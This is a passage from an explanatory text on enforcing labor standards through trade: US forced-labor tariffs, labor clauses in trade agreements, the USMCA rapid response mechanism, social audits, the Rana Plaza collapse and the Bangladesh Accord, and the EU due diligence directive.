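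That argument is sound, because a forced labor ban works better when other large markets adopt it too, but the tariffs are poorly designed to encourage this. Covered goods from most economies without a ban face a 12.5% tariff, while those from economies that have a ban, or have promised one in a trade agreement, generally face 10%. A country that adopts a ban therefore still faces four-fifths of the tariff. The tariff also applies to goods from factories that can prove their workers are free.

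The tariff's exemptions resemble the one Congress removed from Section 307 in 2016. They include raw materials the United States might run short of and products it cannot make in sufficient quantity or at a reasonable price. A tariff with these exemptions has little to do with whether goods were made with forced labor.

The timing suggests another motive. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and Trump replaced them the same day with a 10% surcharge that would expire on 24 July unless Congress extended it. The government opened its forced labor investigations in March and, Holland & Knight noted in May, expected to finish them in time for new tariffs to follow the surcharge. USTR announced the new tariffs on 23 July. *From IEEPA to Section 301*, by the law firm Steptoe, treats them as a continuation of the global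 tariffs under a different statute.

Small businesses challenging President Trump's forced labor tariffs say he used foreign labor standards as a workaround (Murray 2026, *Trump used foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*). Four businesses and 25 states argue that the tariffs far exceed the president's authority (Knauth 2026, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*). The businesses also say that the official report behind the tariffs does not meet the requirements of Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). Section 301 does count a persistent pattern of permitting forced labor as an unreasonable practice (*What You Need to Know About USTR's New Section 301*, 2026). But these tariffs punish countries for buying from others that use forced labor, rather than for permitting it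 themselves.

The tariffs have had some effect on other countries' laws. Ten trading partners have promised to adopt import bans as part of trade agreements with the United States, and USTR says others enacted bans in the weeks before its decision. These governments may not enforce the bans, since a country can pass one to get the lower tariff rate without hiring anyone to inspect cargo.

In 1996, developing countries feared that labor standards would be used this way. Until recently, they had some reason to feel reassured. *New research dispels 'protectionism' myth* (2023), a Cornell University account of work by Desirée LeClercq and colleagues, reports no evidence that countries used the labor provisions in their trade agreements as weapons against partners. Both sides had negotiated those provisions, whereas one government imposed the 2026 tariffs alone. Governments that oppose labor conditions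 in trade will be able to cite those tariffs for years.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A country hit by these tariffs could complain to the WTO with a reasonable chance of winning. The tariffs appear to treat some members better than others and to exceed the maximum rates the United States has promised. They would be hard to defend on moral grounds, because they fall on goods made by free workers.

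But a country that wins its case might still not get a binding ruling. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, complaining that its judges had read duties into the agreements that members never accepted, much as employers complained about the ILO's experts. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which lawyers call "appealing into the void", and the panel's ruling is not binding while the appeal is pending.

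The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not. China could therefore get a binding ruling on the European forced labor ban but probably not on the Uyghur Act, even though the European ban is easier to defend. A government planning a labor-based ban faces less risk from a WTO ruling than it did in 1998, but it is also less protected if the other side retaliates without waiting for one.

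In February 2025, China placed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. A clothing company that sells in both countries may now face penalties in the United States for using the cotton and in China for refusing it.

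## Do labor conditions in trade agreements change what employers do?

Developing countries kept labor standards out of the WTO, but many have accepted them in separate deals with the United States or the European Union. A rich country doesn't have to offer tariffs below its normal rates, so it can ask for something in return. Labor conditionality means attaching labor requirements to a tariff preference or trade agreement and withdrawing benefits if the exporting country breaches them. The exporting country has agreed to these requirements, but it may have had little choice if it depends on one large market.

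| Design | Who brings the case | What they must show | Who pays | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference withdrawn (EU and Cambodia, 2020) | European Commission | Serious and systematic violations of listed conventions | Every exporter of the affected goods | 18 months |
| Quota bonus (US and Cambodia, 1999–2004) | No complaint needed; the US reviewed conditions | Substantial compliance across the industry | Exporters, who lose extra sales | One year per decision |
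| Dispute between states (US and Guatemala) | A government | Repeated failure to enforce labor law, in a way that affects trade | The losing state | Nine years |
| Penalty on one factory (US and Mexico, since 2020) | Anyone may petition the US government | Denial of union rights at that factory | The factory and its customers | Often about three months |

### A reward and a penalty in Cambodia

Until the end of 2004, the United States limited clothing imports from most developing countries. In 1999 it offered Cambodia a larger quota if working conditions in its clothing factories improved. The annual bonus could reach 14% of the quota, and later 18%. The United States never awarded the maximum, but it gave 9% in the early years and 14% by 2004.

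The bonus depended on the industry as a whole, so a factory could neglect its workers and still share the extra quota. The Cambodian government therefore let only factories that accepted ILO inspection export to the United States. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and the ILO published the names of factories that had not fixed the problems the inspectors found.

The reward disappeared when the quotas ended in 2005, but the inspections continued. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that compliance improved more slowly after the ILO stopped naming individual factories in 2006, but did not fall back to earlier levels. This may be because foreign brands still wanted the reports. Nearly every exporting factory was in the program, so researchers have no similar Cambodian factories to compare them with.

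The European Union later penalized Cambodia. It charges the poorest countries no tariffs on any exports except arms, but in August 2020 it withdrew this preference from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth roughly €1 billion a year. Most of the affected clothing then faced a tariff of about 12%. The EU acted mainly because Cambodia had dissolved the main opposition party and restricted free speech and association. It acknowledged that Cambodia had made some progress on labor rights.

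A factory owner in Phnom Penh could not avoid the tariff by treating workers better, and had no power to legalize the opposition party. The government had that power but kept the party banned. Like the rulers of Belarus, Cambodia's leaders had more to lose from organized opponents than from foreign disapproval. Orders had also collapsed in the pandemic, so it is hard to tell how many jobs were lost because of the tariff.

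### Does neglecting labor law affect trade?

In April 2008, the American union federation AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan workers' organizations complained to the US government that Guatemala was not enforcing its labor laws. They relied on a 2004 trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Only a government could take the matter to an arbitration panel, and the United States negotiated for years before doing so. The panel ruled in June 2017, and neither side could appeal, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026).

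The United States had to prove that Guatemala's failure to enforce its labor laws was "sustained or recurring" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But it held that such a failure affects trade only if it gives a competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the two countries. The panel didn't require proof that prices or trade volumes had changed, but it still found such an advantage at only one company. The United States lost because one instance was not a recurring failure.

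This test applies the competition argument in the ILO's preamble literally, and it is very hard to meet. A company that fires a union's founders avoids the raises the union might have won, but nobody knows how large those raises would have been. Even a victory would have had limited force, because the agreement capped the fine for labor violations at $15 million a year, before adjustment for inflation, and the government would have paid it rather than the companies that ignored the court orders.

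The EU brought a similar complaint against South Korea in December 2018. Their trade agreement committed both sides to respect freedom of association in law and practice, and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions. Korean law kept dismissed workers and some self-employed workers out of unions. Korea argued that a trade agreement could cover only trade-related labor matters.

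In January 2021 the panel rejected Korea's argument, because these commitments lacked the wording about affecting trade over which the United States had lost its case, and because a right to organize could hardly apply only to workers who made exports. The panel found that parts of Korea's union law breached the agreement. It also held that Korea's efforts to ratify the conventions, though slow, were enough to meet the weaker promise.

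The EU could not impose a trade penalty under this part of the agreement. Korea nevertheless ratified three of the conventions in April 2021. It had amended its union law a month before the ruling, and its president had promised ratification in the 2017 election campaign. The case therefore probably sped up a reform that already had support.

The United States responded to its defeat by changing the test in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. A failure to enforce labor law now counts as affecting trade if it involves a business that exports to another member or competes with that member's goods. A panel must presume that the failure affected trade unless the accused government proves otherwise.

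### Penalizing a single factory

The USMCA also created the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which lets the United States act against a single workplace in Mexico that denies its workers the right to organize and bargain. It covers workplaces in manufacturing, services and mining that export or compete with imports, but not farms. American unions and congressional Democrats wanted it because they thought earlier labor promises could not be enforced.

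The main target of the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism was the protection contract. Mexican employers signed these contracts with friendly unions, often without their workers' knowledge, which kept out unions the workers might have chosen themselves. In 2019 Mexico passed a law that required workers to vote on all such contracts by May 2023. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen 2024) suggests why Mexico accepted a foreign penalty for its own companies. A government that wants a reform but expects employers to lobby against it later can use an outside penalty to keep itself from backing down.

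One of the first cases concerned a General Motors truck plant at Silao, in central Mexico. In April 2021, Mexican inspectors halted a vote on the old union's contract after finding that someone had destroyed ballots. The table shows each stage of the case.

| Step | Time allowed | At Silao |
|---|---|---|
| Someone files a petition or reports a violation | No limit | A tip came through a hotline |
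| A US committee checks whether the evidence is credible | 30 days for a petition | The US opened the case itself |
| The US asks Mexico for a review and may leave customs bills open | – | 12 May 2021 |
| Mexico answers, then investigates | 10 days to answer, 45 in all | Mexico agreed to review the case |
| The two governments negotiate a remedy | 10 days | They announced a plan on 9 July |
| The company and the authorities carry out the remedy | Set in each plan | Workers voted again in August and rejected the contract |
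| The US closes the case | – | 22 September 2021 |

If the governments disagree, either can ask a panel of labor experts to decide. The United States can cancel the factory's tariff preference or penalize its goods if a violation continues. Repeated violations can lead to an import ban.

The customs measure puts pressure on the company from the start. The factory's goods can still enter the United States, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026). But the United States postpones its final calculation of the duties on them, so the importer doesn't know whether it will later owe the full tariff. GM's trucks normally faced a 25% tariff, or $10,000 on a truck valued at $40,000. GM could easily stop that risk from growing by allowing an honest vote.

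In February 2022 the workers elected an independent union, SINTTIA, in a vote with 5,478 ballots. The union won a raise of 8.5% that May and another 10% within a year, or about 19% in total. Prices in Mexico rose by about 16% over 2021 and 2022, so real pay rose by roughly 3%. The workers could also now replace the people who bargained for them, which was a larger change than the gain in pay.

### More than fifty cases

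The Mexican labor ministry had counted 52 cases under the mechanism by 12 November 2026, according to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). The ministry had finished 49 investigations and found no sign of a violation in 14 of them. In early December, an employers' lawyer counted 54 cases covering about 70,000 workers, according to El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026).

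The remedies have helped many workers who lost their jobs for organizing. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) found that nearly two-thirds of the cases concluded by mid-2025 led to reinstatement. Tridonex, an auto parts maker, paid at least 154 dismissed workers more than $600,000 in back pay (USTR 2024), or about $3,900 each.

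Most workers counted as beneficiaries received much less money, or none, and many benefited by getting a fair vote. The US government's tally in late 2024, quoted in *The USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism* (2025), was 36,000 workers and nearly $6 million in back pay and benefits, an average of less than $170 each.

Lasting changes have been less common than reinstatement. Brookings reports that by August 2025, workers in 11 of 32 concluded cases had gained a new union or a new or revised contract. Such gains became rarer after 2023. Half of the 32 cases ended during Mexico's review, and it is unclear whether such a case counts as a first offense if the factory breaks the rules again.

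Companies sometimes concede more than the Mexican investigation requires. At Corporación de Occidente in Jalisco, investigators found no proof that the company had dismissed people for union activity. After talks between the two governments, the company still offered to rehire seven people and to reinstate or compensate five others, according to El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026). The investigators may have missed something, or the company may have found settling cheaper than continuing a dispute over access to the American market.

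Other employers resisted. Teksid, a maker of engine parts, fired seven workers after a US labor official interviewed them, and the remedy did not reinstate them. VU Manufacturing, which made car interiors, closed its plant after two cases and never signed a contract with the new union. The company had been close to bankruptcy before the first petition, so the closure may not have been a response to the mechanism.

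The mechanism usually works quickly once the United States sends Mexico a request. In more than a dozen cases resolved by August 2025, the typical time from request to announced resolution was about three months, based on dates published by the U.S. Department of Labor. The shortest case took 54 days and the longest 314. These figures exclude the time before the request and cases that are still open.

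More recent cases have been slower. Wallace (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes four petitions that produced formal remedies only in February 2026. Unions had filed one of them more than fifteen months earlier, in October 2024. A dispute that goes to a panel can also take much longer than the review. In the first panel case, about a mine in Zacatecas, unions petitioned in May 2023 and the United States lost in April 2024 (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision*).

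### Have wages and rights improved more widely?

Eight contracts that followed cases in the auto industry raised pay by an average of 8.5%, when inflation was 5.5% a year. They covered 21,348 workers, while Mexico has more than five million in manufacturing. The United Steelworkers, an American union, estimates that the mechanism has reached about 1% of workers in mining and manufacturing, and average pay in the export industries has followed its earlier trend, according to El Economista's *Mecanismo de Respuesta Rápida alcanza al 1% de la fuerza laboral minera* (2026).

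The threat of a case can change the behavior of employers who never face one. Brookings cites an independent union's successful campaign at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, where nobody used the mechanism. The example is suggestive, but the managers may have had other reasons to give way. Mexico's own reform reached far more people than the American cases did. By the May 2023 deadline, workers had approved 17,098 existing contracts covering about four million union members.

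Nobody has yet isolated the mechanism's effect with a controlled comparison. Bown and Claussen propose comparing factories it covers with factories it does not. Such a study would also need to track suppliers, because an exporter might respond to higher wages by buying more from firms the mechanism does not cover.

Studies of trade agreements more generally give mixed results. Moonhawk Kim's *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) found that countries improved labor rights before signing trade agreements with the United States. This fits the idea that governments try hardest before they get the agreement they want. After signing, they have less reason to keep improving labor rights unless they expect someone to enforce the agreement.

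Labor provisions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Abman and colleagues (2023), cited by Bown and Claussen, studied 101 developing countries and found evidence that child labor bans in regional trade agreements increased employment among 14- to 17-year-olds. Families may have sent older children to work when younger ones could no longer earn. A fall in work by younger children would therefore show only part of the ban's effect.

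Labor provisions do not appear to have closed markets to poorer countries. In *Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements* (2022), Carrère, Olarreaga and Raess found no average effect on trade, and somewhat higher exports from low-income countries to rich ones. The increase came mainly from agreements that provided for cooperation on labor. As with ILO conventions, however, the countries that sign these agreements may be those already willing to reform.

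### Who decides which factories to investigate?

The United States can investigate a Mexican factory based on a credible petition, but Mexico can bring a case against an American factory only if US labor authorities have already issued an order against it. In practice, this shields nearly all American factories. In Mexico, the auto industry accounts for 62.5% of complaints, according to El Economista's *Más del 60% de las quejas laborales en el MLRR se concentran* (2026). The auto industry is Mexico's largest export industry and competes directly with unionized plants in the United States.

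American unions, which gain if Mexican labor becomes more expensive, helped bring many of the early cases. That interest doesn't make the complaints false. Mexican workers asked for many of the investigations themselves, and a rigged union vote is a violation whoever reports it. Workers on export farms cannot use the mechanism, even if their employer treats them worse than a car plant treats its workers. In September 2026, Canadian and Mexican unions called for the mechanism to cover agriculture and to apply fully in the United States and Canada (Trade Justice Network, *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections*, 2026).

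Mexican employers object instead that companies cannot defend themselves properly. Juan Carlos de la Vega, the lawyer who counted 54 cases, says companies don't get a copy of a confidential complaint and investigators accept videos or screenshots taken out of context. He wants every case to go through Mexico's own labor conciliation center first. Confidentiality does make a defense harder, but the firings at Teksid show why workers ask for it. Sending every case through the center first would also give employers more time to pressure witnesses.

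Trade penalties can hurt the workers they are supposed to protect. When a whole country loses a trade preference, factories that obeyed the law lose orders along with those that did not. The Cambodian bonus avoided this harm because the worst outcome was slower growth, but it depended on quotas that no longer exist. A government could still offer lower tariffs as a reward if its normal tariffs were high enough for exporters to care. Penalizing a single factory spares law-abiding competitors, but its workers can still lose their jobs.

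All four designs depend on a government willing to act and to pay for the work. Congress set aside $30 million to monitor labor commitments under the USMCA and $180 million to support Mexico's reforms. Together that is $5,000 for each of the 42,000 workers the United States says the mechanism had helped by January 2025. This figure overstates the cost of the cases, since most of the money went to courts, inspectors and training that serve other workers too, but it suggests that the mechanism would be expensive to copy.

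Mexico cut the budgets of its labor institutions in 2025, and the Trump administration cut funding for groups that help workers use the mechanism, including the Solidarity Center, an American organization that supports unions abroad. Cases continued despite these cuts, and Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counts 20 between January 2025 and late October 2026. According to Inside Trade, the labor law scholar Desirée LeClercq thinks the Trump administration has been more willing than its predecessor to take cases at smaller workplaces.

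The agreement is now less secure. At the joint review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend it by another 16 years. The agreement and its dispute procedures remain in force until July 2036, but the three countries must now review it every year (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026). The United States can demand changes at each review, and Mexico can ask for limits on the labor mechanism in return.

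In October 2026 the United States opened a case against Carolina Performance Fabrics, which makes car textiles, a month after a Mexican union filed a petition. By the end of November, Mexico had rejected the American assessment and cleared the company, El Economista reports. If the United States still believes there was a violation, it can ask for a panel.

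## Can buyers enforce labor standards where governments do not?

Unlike most governments, a clothing brand can inspect a foreign factory before deciding whether to order from it. In the 1990s, campaigners traced well-known brands' clothes and shoes to sweatshops, and many brands responded by writing codes of conduct for their suppliers. A typical code bans child and forced labor, requires at least the legal minimum wage, limits weekly working hours and sets some safety rules.

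Brands check whether suppliers follow their codes mainly through social audits, which are private inspections of working conditions that a company pays for. The auditor usually spends a day or two at the factory, walking through the building, reading payroll and time records, and interviewing some workers. The auditor then lists the violations, and the factory agrees to a corrective action plan with a deadline for fixing each one. If an auditor later finds that the managers ignored the plan, the brand can move its orders to another supplier.

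### Who pays the auditor?

Either the factory or the buyer pays for the audit, and neither gains much from a bad report. The factory may lose orders, and the buyer may have to find another supplier. An auditing firm that fails many factories may also lose work to a more lenient one. The surgeons who certified the ages of British mill children had a similar conflict of interest. *Monitoring the Monitors* found that what auditors report depends partly on their training and experience, and on whether they have an ongoing relationship with the factory.

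Factories often know when the auditor is coming. Managers can unlock the fire exits for the day, send the youngest workers home and tell the others what to say. Some keep a second set of time records for the auditor, in which a machinist who works 75 hours a week may appear to work 58. The auditor has perhaps an afternoon to find this. The audit also will not cover an unauthorized subcontractor who is sewing some of the shirts.

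A brand's buying department can undermine the brand's labor code. Suppose it changes the color of 50,000 shirts shortly before shipping but keeps the delivery date. The factory can refuse and lose the order, or run its machines into the night and break the code's limit on working hours. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) cites an ILO survey in which 52% of suppliers had accepted orders at prices below their production costs.

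A single brand's threat to leave is also fairly weak. A factory that sells a brand a tenth of its output can often sell that tenth to a less demanding buyer, while the brand may pay more for its shirts than its rivals do.

### Do audited factories improve?

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) examined Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike had put considerable money and staff into the program, but monitoring alone produced only limited results. Conditions improved significantly where suppliers also got help scheduling their work and raising quality and efficiency. This makes sense, since a factory that plans its orders well has less need for last-minute overtime. But if the help went mainly to suppliers that were already willing to improve, the comparison exaggerates how much the help mattered.

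Kuruvilla and three colleagues studied Chinese factories supplying two companies, one in clothing and one in home products. According to the summary of their results in Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, factories with higher audit scores did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security. Neither did factories that sold a larger share of their output to the buyer or had supplied it for longer. The result for output share is discouraging because a brand might expect more influence over a factory that depends on its orders.

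Violations remain common in the industry. ILO research that Anner cites found that noncompliance with the legal minimum wage ranged from 25% to 53% in major clothing-exporting countries, including India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

Codes seem to work best in countries where they are least needed. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found them most effective in countries with binding state commitments to protect workers, a free press and active, independent campaign groups. Distelhorst (2018), in *Production Goes Global*, similarly found that factories in China were much less compliant than those in countries with stronger regulators and civil society. Private audits may therefore supplement public enforcement, but they are a poor replacement for it.

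### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private labor standard, three weeks before the fire. Two inspectors had approved it in nine areas, including health and safety. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) describes workers trapped behind barred windows, with only one exit open.

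RINA replied that the factory had met the standard when its inspectors visited about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed afterward (statement reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). That could be true of the exits, because a manager can lock a door as soon as an inspector leaves, but it is harder to believe of the bars on the windows. KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, had also sent auditors four times, and by the last audit they reported no remaining fire safety problems.

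In 2020 a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* points out that the owners received no sentence. Arson would not explain why the workers couldn't get out.

Rana Plaza was a building near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, but factory managers ordered the workers back inside.

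Auditors had visited the building before it collapsed, but none was assigned to check its structure. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had audited one floor in June 2012. The company's statement *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that a German government body that handles complaints against multinationals found that the audit had not covered the building's structure. Bureau Veritas had audited for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. BTW Media reports that, according to the Canadian court record, Loblaw had not expressly asked for a structural assessment and social auditors were not structural engineers.

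An auditor hired to check payrolls can't fairly be blamed for missing weak columns. But ECCHR, a human rights group that brought the German complaint, argues in *More for show than safety* that TÜV Rheinland's report described the construction quality as good. The group also says the report missed child labor, forced overtime and the absence of unions, all of which a social audit is supposed to find.

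### A contract between brands and unions

Unions and labor groups had proposed a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, but few brands would sign. A brand that joined early would have had to help pay for repairs while its rivals did not. WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) recounts that campaigners then focused first on H&M and, after that, on several of its competitors. About 40 companies had signed a modified version of the agreement by the time it started in May 2013, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

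The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract that brands signed with two global union federations and unions in Bangladesh. It addressed most of the weaknesses of a company code of conduct.

| Weakness of a company code | Remedy in the Accord |
|---|---|
| The factory or its customer chooses the auditor | A committee with equal numbers of union and company members, and a neutral chair from the ILO, chose an independent chief inspector |
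| Findings stay private | Managers and worker representatives got the report within two weeks, and the public within six more at most |
| Another buyer replaces the one that leaves | Every member had to stop buying from a factory that persistently refused repairs |
| The factory cannot afford repairs | Brands had to agree on terms that made repairs affordable, or help through loans or direct payments |
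| Workers cannot enforce the promise | Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award |

The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also promised not to reduce their orders from their main suppliers for two years, if this was commercially viable. Without that promise, a brand could have avoided the cost of repairs by moving its orders to another country. A factory that had to close for repairs was required to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

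The global unions brought arbitration cases accusing two brands of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. A tribunal in The Hague ruled unanimously that the cases could go ahead. Both brands then settled and agreed to pay substantial sums toward repairs at supplier factories (Nova and Gutierrez 2018, *Accord Update*). The second settlement, in January 2018, was for $2.3 million. Under an ordinary code, neither factory owners nor workers have a comparable way to get money from a brand.

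### What did the inspectors get fixed?

In 2013, 97% of Accord factories had gates that could lock or block an escape route. By March 2018, 96.5% of factories had fixed this, Anner reports. Engineers had found 131,953 fire, electrical and structural hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74%. They also found 50 factories in such danger of collapse that workers had to leave temporarily. The program cost about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 a factory, not counting repairs.

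Nova and Gutierrez give a higher repair rate for July 2018, 85% of 86,000 hazards. The figures probably differ because Anner includes problems found at follow-up inspections. Most factories were late by either measure. In March 2018, 1,247 factories were behind the original schedule, and 823 still lacked a fire alarm system that met the standard.

Almost 30 companies, mostly American, formed a separate program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The companies ran it themselves, and unions had no right to take them to arbitration. According to the Alliance's final report in 2018, summarized in New Age's *Bangladesh* (2018), 93% of repairs were complete. The Alliance had finished work at 428 factories and dropped 178 for lack of progress, more than the 96 the Accord had dropped by March 2018.

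Those figures weaken the case that the contract with the unions made the difference. Each program reported its own results, and the Alliance worked alongside a larger rival that campaigners held up as the better model, so it might have done less without that rival. But in both programs, an owner who refused repairs lost many customers at once, which probably mattered more to the owner than whether a union could sue those customers. Arbitration put pressure on the brands, which a program run by brands has less reason to do.

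Factories outside both programs made much less progress on repairs. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, 346 of 400 factories under government supervision had finished less than 20% of their repairs when those under the Accord were 89% complete. The government-supervised factories did not have the same large customers threatening to leave, and may have had less money for repairs, so better inspectors can't explain the whole gap.

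### Why safety improved more than wages

Buyers paid factories less for each garment while the engineers were at work. Anner surveyed 223 Bangladeshi factories and found that the average price of a garment fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. That 39-cent fall was larger than the average profit in 2016, which was 7.69%, or about 36 cents a garment. Buyers also cut the average time for making and shipping an order from 93 days to 86. The employers' association helped arrange access to the factories, and owners have an interest in complaining about prices, but import data support their complaint. The price of trousers shipped to the United States fell by 11% between 2015 and 2017, while the price of cotton rose by 22%.

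After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh's government raised the monthly minimum wage from 3,000 taka to 5,300, which was worth $68 at the time. By February 2018 it was worth $63.60. This 6.5% drop, which Anner calls a fall in real wages, reflects only the exchange rate. Prices had been rising by more than 5% a year, so the loss to workers who stayed on the minimum was larger.

Union rights improved briefly. The government registered 228 new garment unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, when foreign pressure was strongest, and then began rejecting more applications.

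The simplest reason for the difference is that the Accord covered safety and not pay. It could protect union members only in limited cases, for example when managers punished them for raising a safety problem. The brands had good reasons to accept that scope and refuse a wider one. A factory pays for a fire door once, but raising pay by $10 a month for 1,500 workers adds $180,000 in expenses every year. Brands and factory owners would also lose sales if their rivals did not have to match the raise. A collapsed building damages a brand far more than low wages, which customers have mostly come to accept.

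Building safety is also easier to inspect than working hours or the treatment of unions. An engineer who sees a new staircase can be fairly sure it will be there next month, whereas overtime records may be false and a manager can threaten a union organizer in private. The government also had less reason to object to structural repairs than to stronger unions.

None of this proves that a binding agreement on wages would fail. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative to ordinary codes and audits has reached a significant scale, so there is little evidence either way. Brands would have to pay higher prices for as long as the agreement lasted and trust their competitors to do the same.

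### Factory owners join the board

The Bangladeshi government, under pressure from factory owners, resisted letting the Accord's inspectors stay. In June 2020 the Accord's staff and duties passed to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which brands, unions and factory owners run together. The brands' contract with the unions survived, but the owners gained a say over the people who inspect them. *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023), by the Bangladeshi think tank CPD, reports late data, pressure on the council's independence and slow progress on some fire repairs.

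Inspections and repairs have continued. By June 2026 the RMG Sustainability Council covered 1,773 factories and had confirmed repairs to 81% of 156,325 hazards, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

Boiler repairs are far behind. The Accord did not originally cover boilers, and it started a trial only after one exploded at the Multifabs garment factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* criticizes TÜV Rheinland for an earlier audit of that factory that did not mention the Accord's published findings. The council has confirmed repairs to only 13% of 23,871 boiler hazards, though it began regular follow-up inspections only in June 2025. All 641 boilers with critical defects have had repairs or been shut down.

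In November 2025 the council also began taking complaints about wages, child labor and union rights, starting with 58 brands and 1,185 factories (Mirdha 2025, *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety*). Investigating complaints does much less than setting wages would, but it covers problems that the original Accord left out.

The brands and unions have extended the model through a wider agreement, the International Accord. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed it. These brands buy from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ 3.4 million workers. In Pakistan, where work began in 2023, the program had inspected nearly all of its 458 factories by August 2026, according to the International Accord's *Supplier Briefing #10* (2026). Member brands' purchases there rose from $3.5 billion in 2024 to more than $4.5 billion, so the inspections have not driven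 buyers away, though new members may account for some of the rise. Workers had filed over 345 complaints, most often about forced overtime, bad drinking water and verbal abuse, and the program had resolved about 65 of them.

### From voluntary contracts to European law

A brand can still refuse to sign such an agreement. In 2024 the European Union adopted a due diligence directive that would require large companies to look for serious abuses among their suppliers and act on them. Companies and governments worried about the cost, and the EU delayed the directive in 2025 and cut it back in *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026).

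| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales |
| Routine review | Every year | Every five years |
| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship in severe cases | Suspend it |
| Limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide sales | 3% of worldwide sales |
| Victims' claims for damages | Common EU rules | Mainly national law |
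| First applies | 2027 | July 2029 |

The changes removed about 70% of the companies from the directive and left an estimated 2,907, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The remaining companies could still face large penalties, since 3% of €1.5 billion is €45 million. Companies from outside Europe must also comply if they sell enough there. Hiring an auditor does not by itself protect a company from a claim for damages.

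But the directive gives the authorities much less information about factories than the Accord gave its engineers. It does not require independent factory inspections, and a company may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information another way. The factories that supply the International Accord's brands have about 1,700 workers each on average, so companies won't be able to question most of them routinely. And if a large retailer suspends a dangerous factory, a brand with 4,000 employees may legally take over the orders.

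## Where does banned work go?

When a law takes children out of factories, some go to school and others find work that the law does not cover. The leakage rate measures this shift by dividing the increase in a practice where a rule does not apply by the decrease where it does. If a ban removes 1,000 child jobs from factories but adds 600 in small workshops, the leakage rate is 60% and the ban has removed 400 jobs overall.

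The new jobs may also be worse than the old ones. If workshops harm a child twice as much as factories, those 600 jobs do as much harm as 1,200 factory jobs, and the ban increases the total harm even though fewer children work. A ban reduces the total harm only if the leakage rate, multiplied by how harmful the new work is relative to the old, is less than one. With leakage of 60%, workshops must be less than about 1.7 times as harmful as factories. This calculation leaves out the income families lose when a child stops working.

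Work can leave a regulated factory by several routes. One is homework, meaning paid production at home for an employer or dealer.

| Route | How the work escapes the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller firms | The rule applies only above a certain size | A mill with nine workers under the 1906 night-work convention |
| Subcontracting | A factory that obeys the rule passes orders to one that does not | An unregistered workshop sews part of a shirt order |
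| Homework | Inspectors rarely enter homes | A family glues matchboxes at the kitchen table |
| Self-employment | The rule protects only employees | A dealer treats a seamstress as an independent business |
| Informal work | Nobody registers the business or the job | A child dismissed from a factory breaks stones |
| Other countries | The law stops at the border | Solar panels with Xinjiang materials go to another market |

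### The sweated trades

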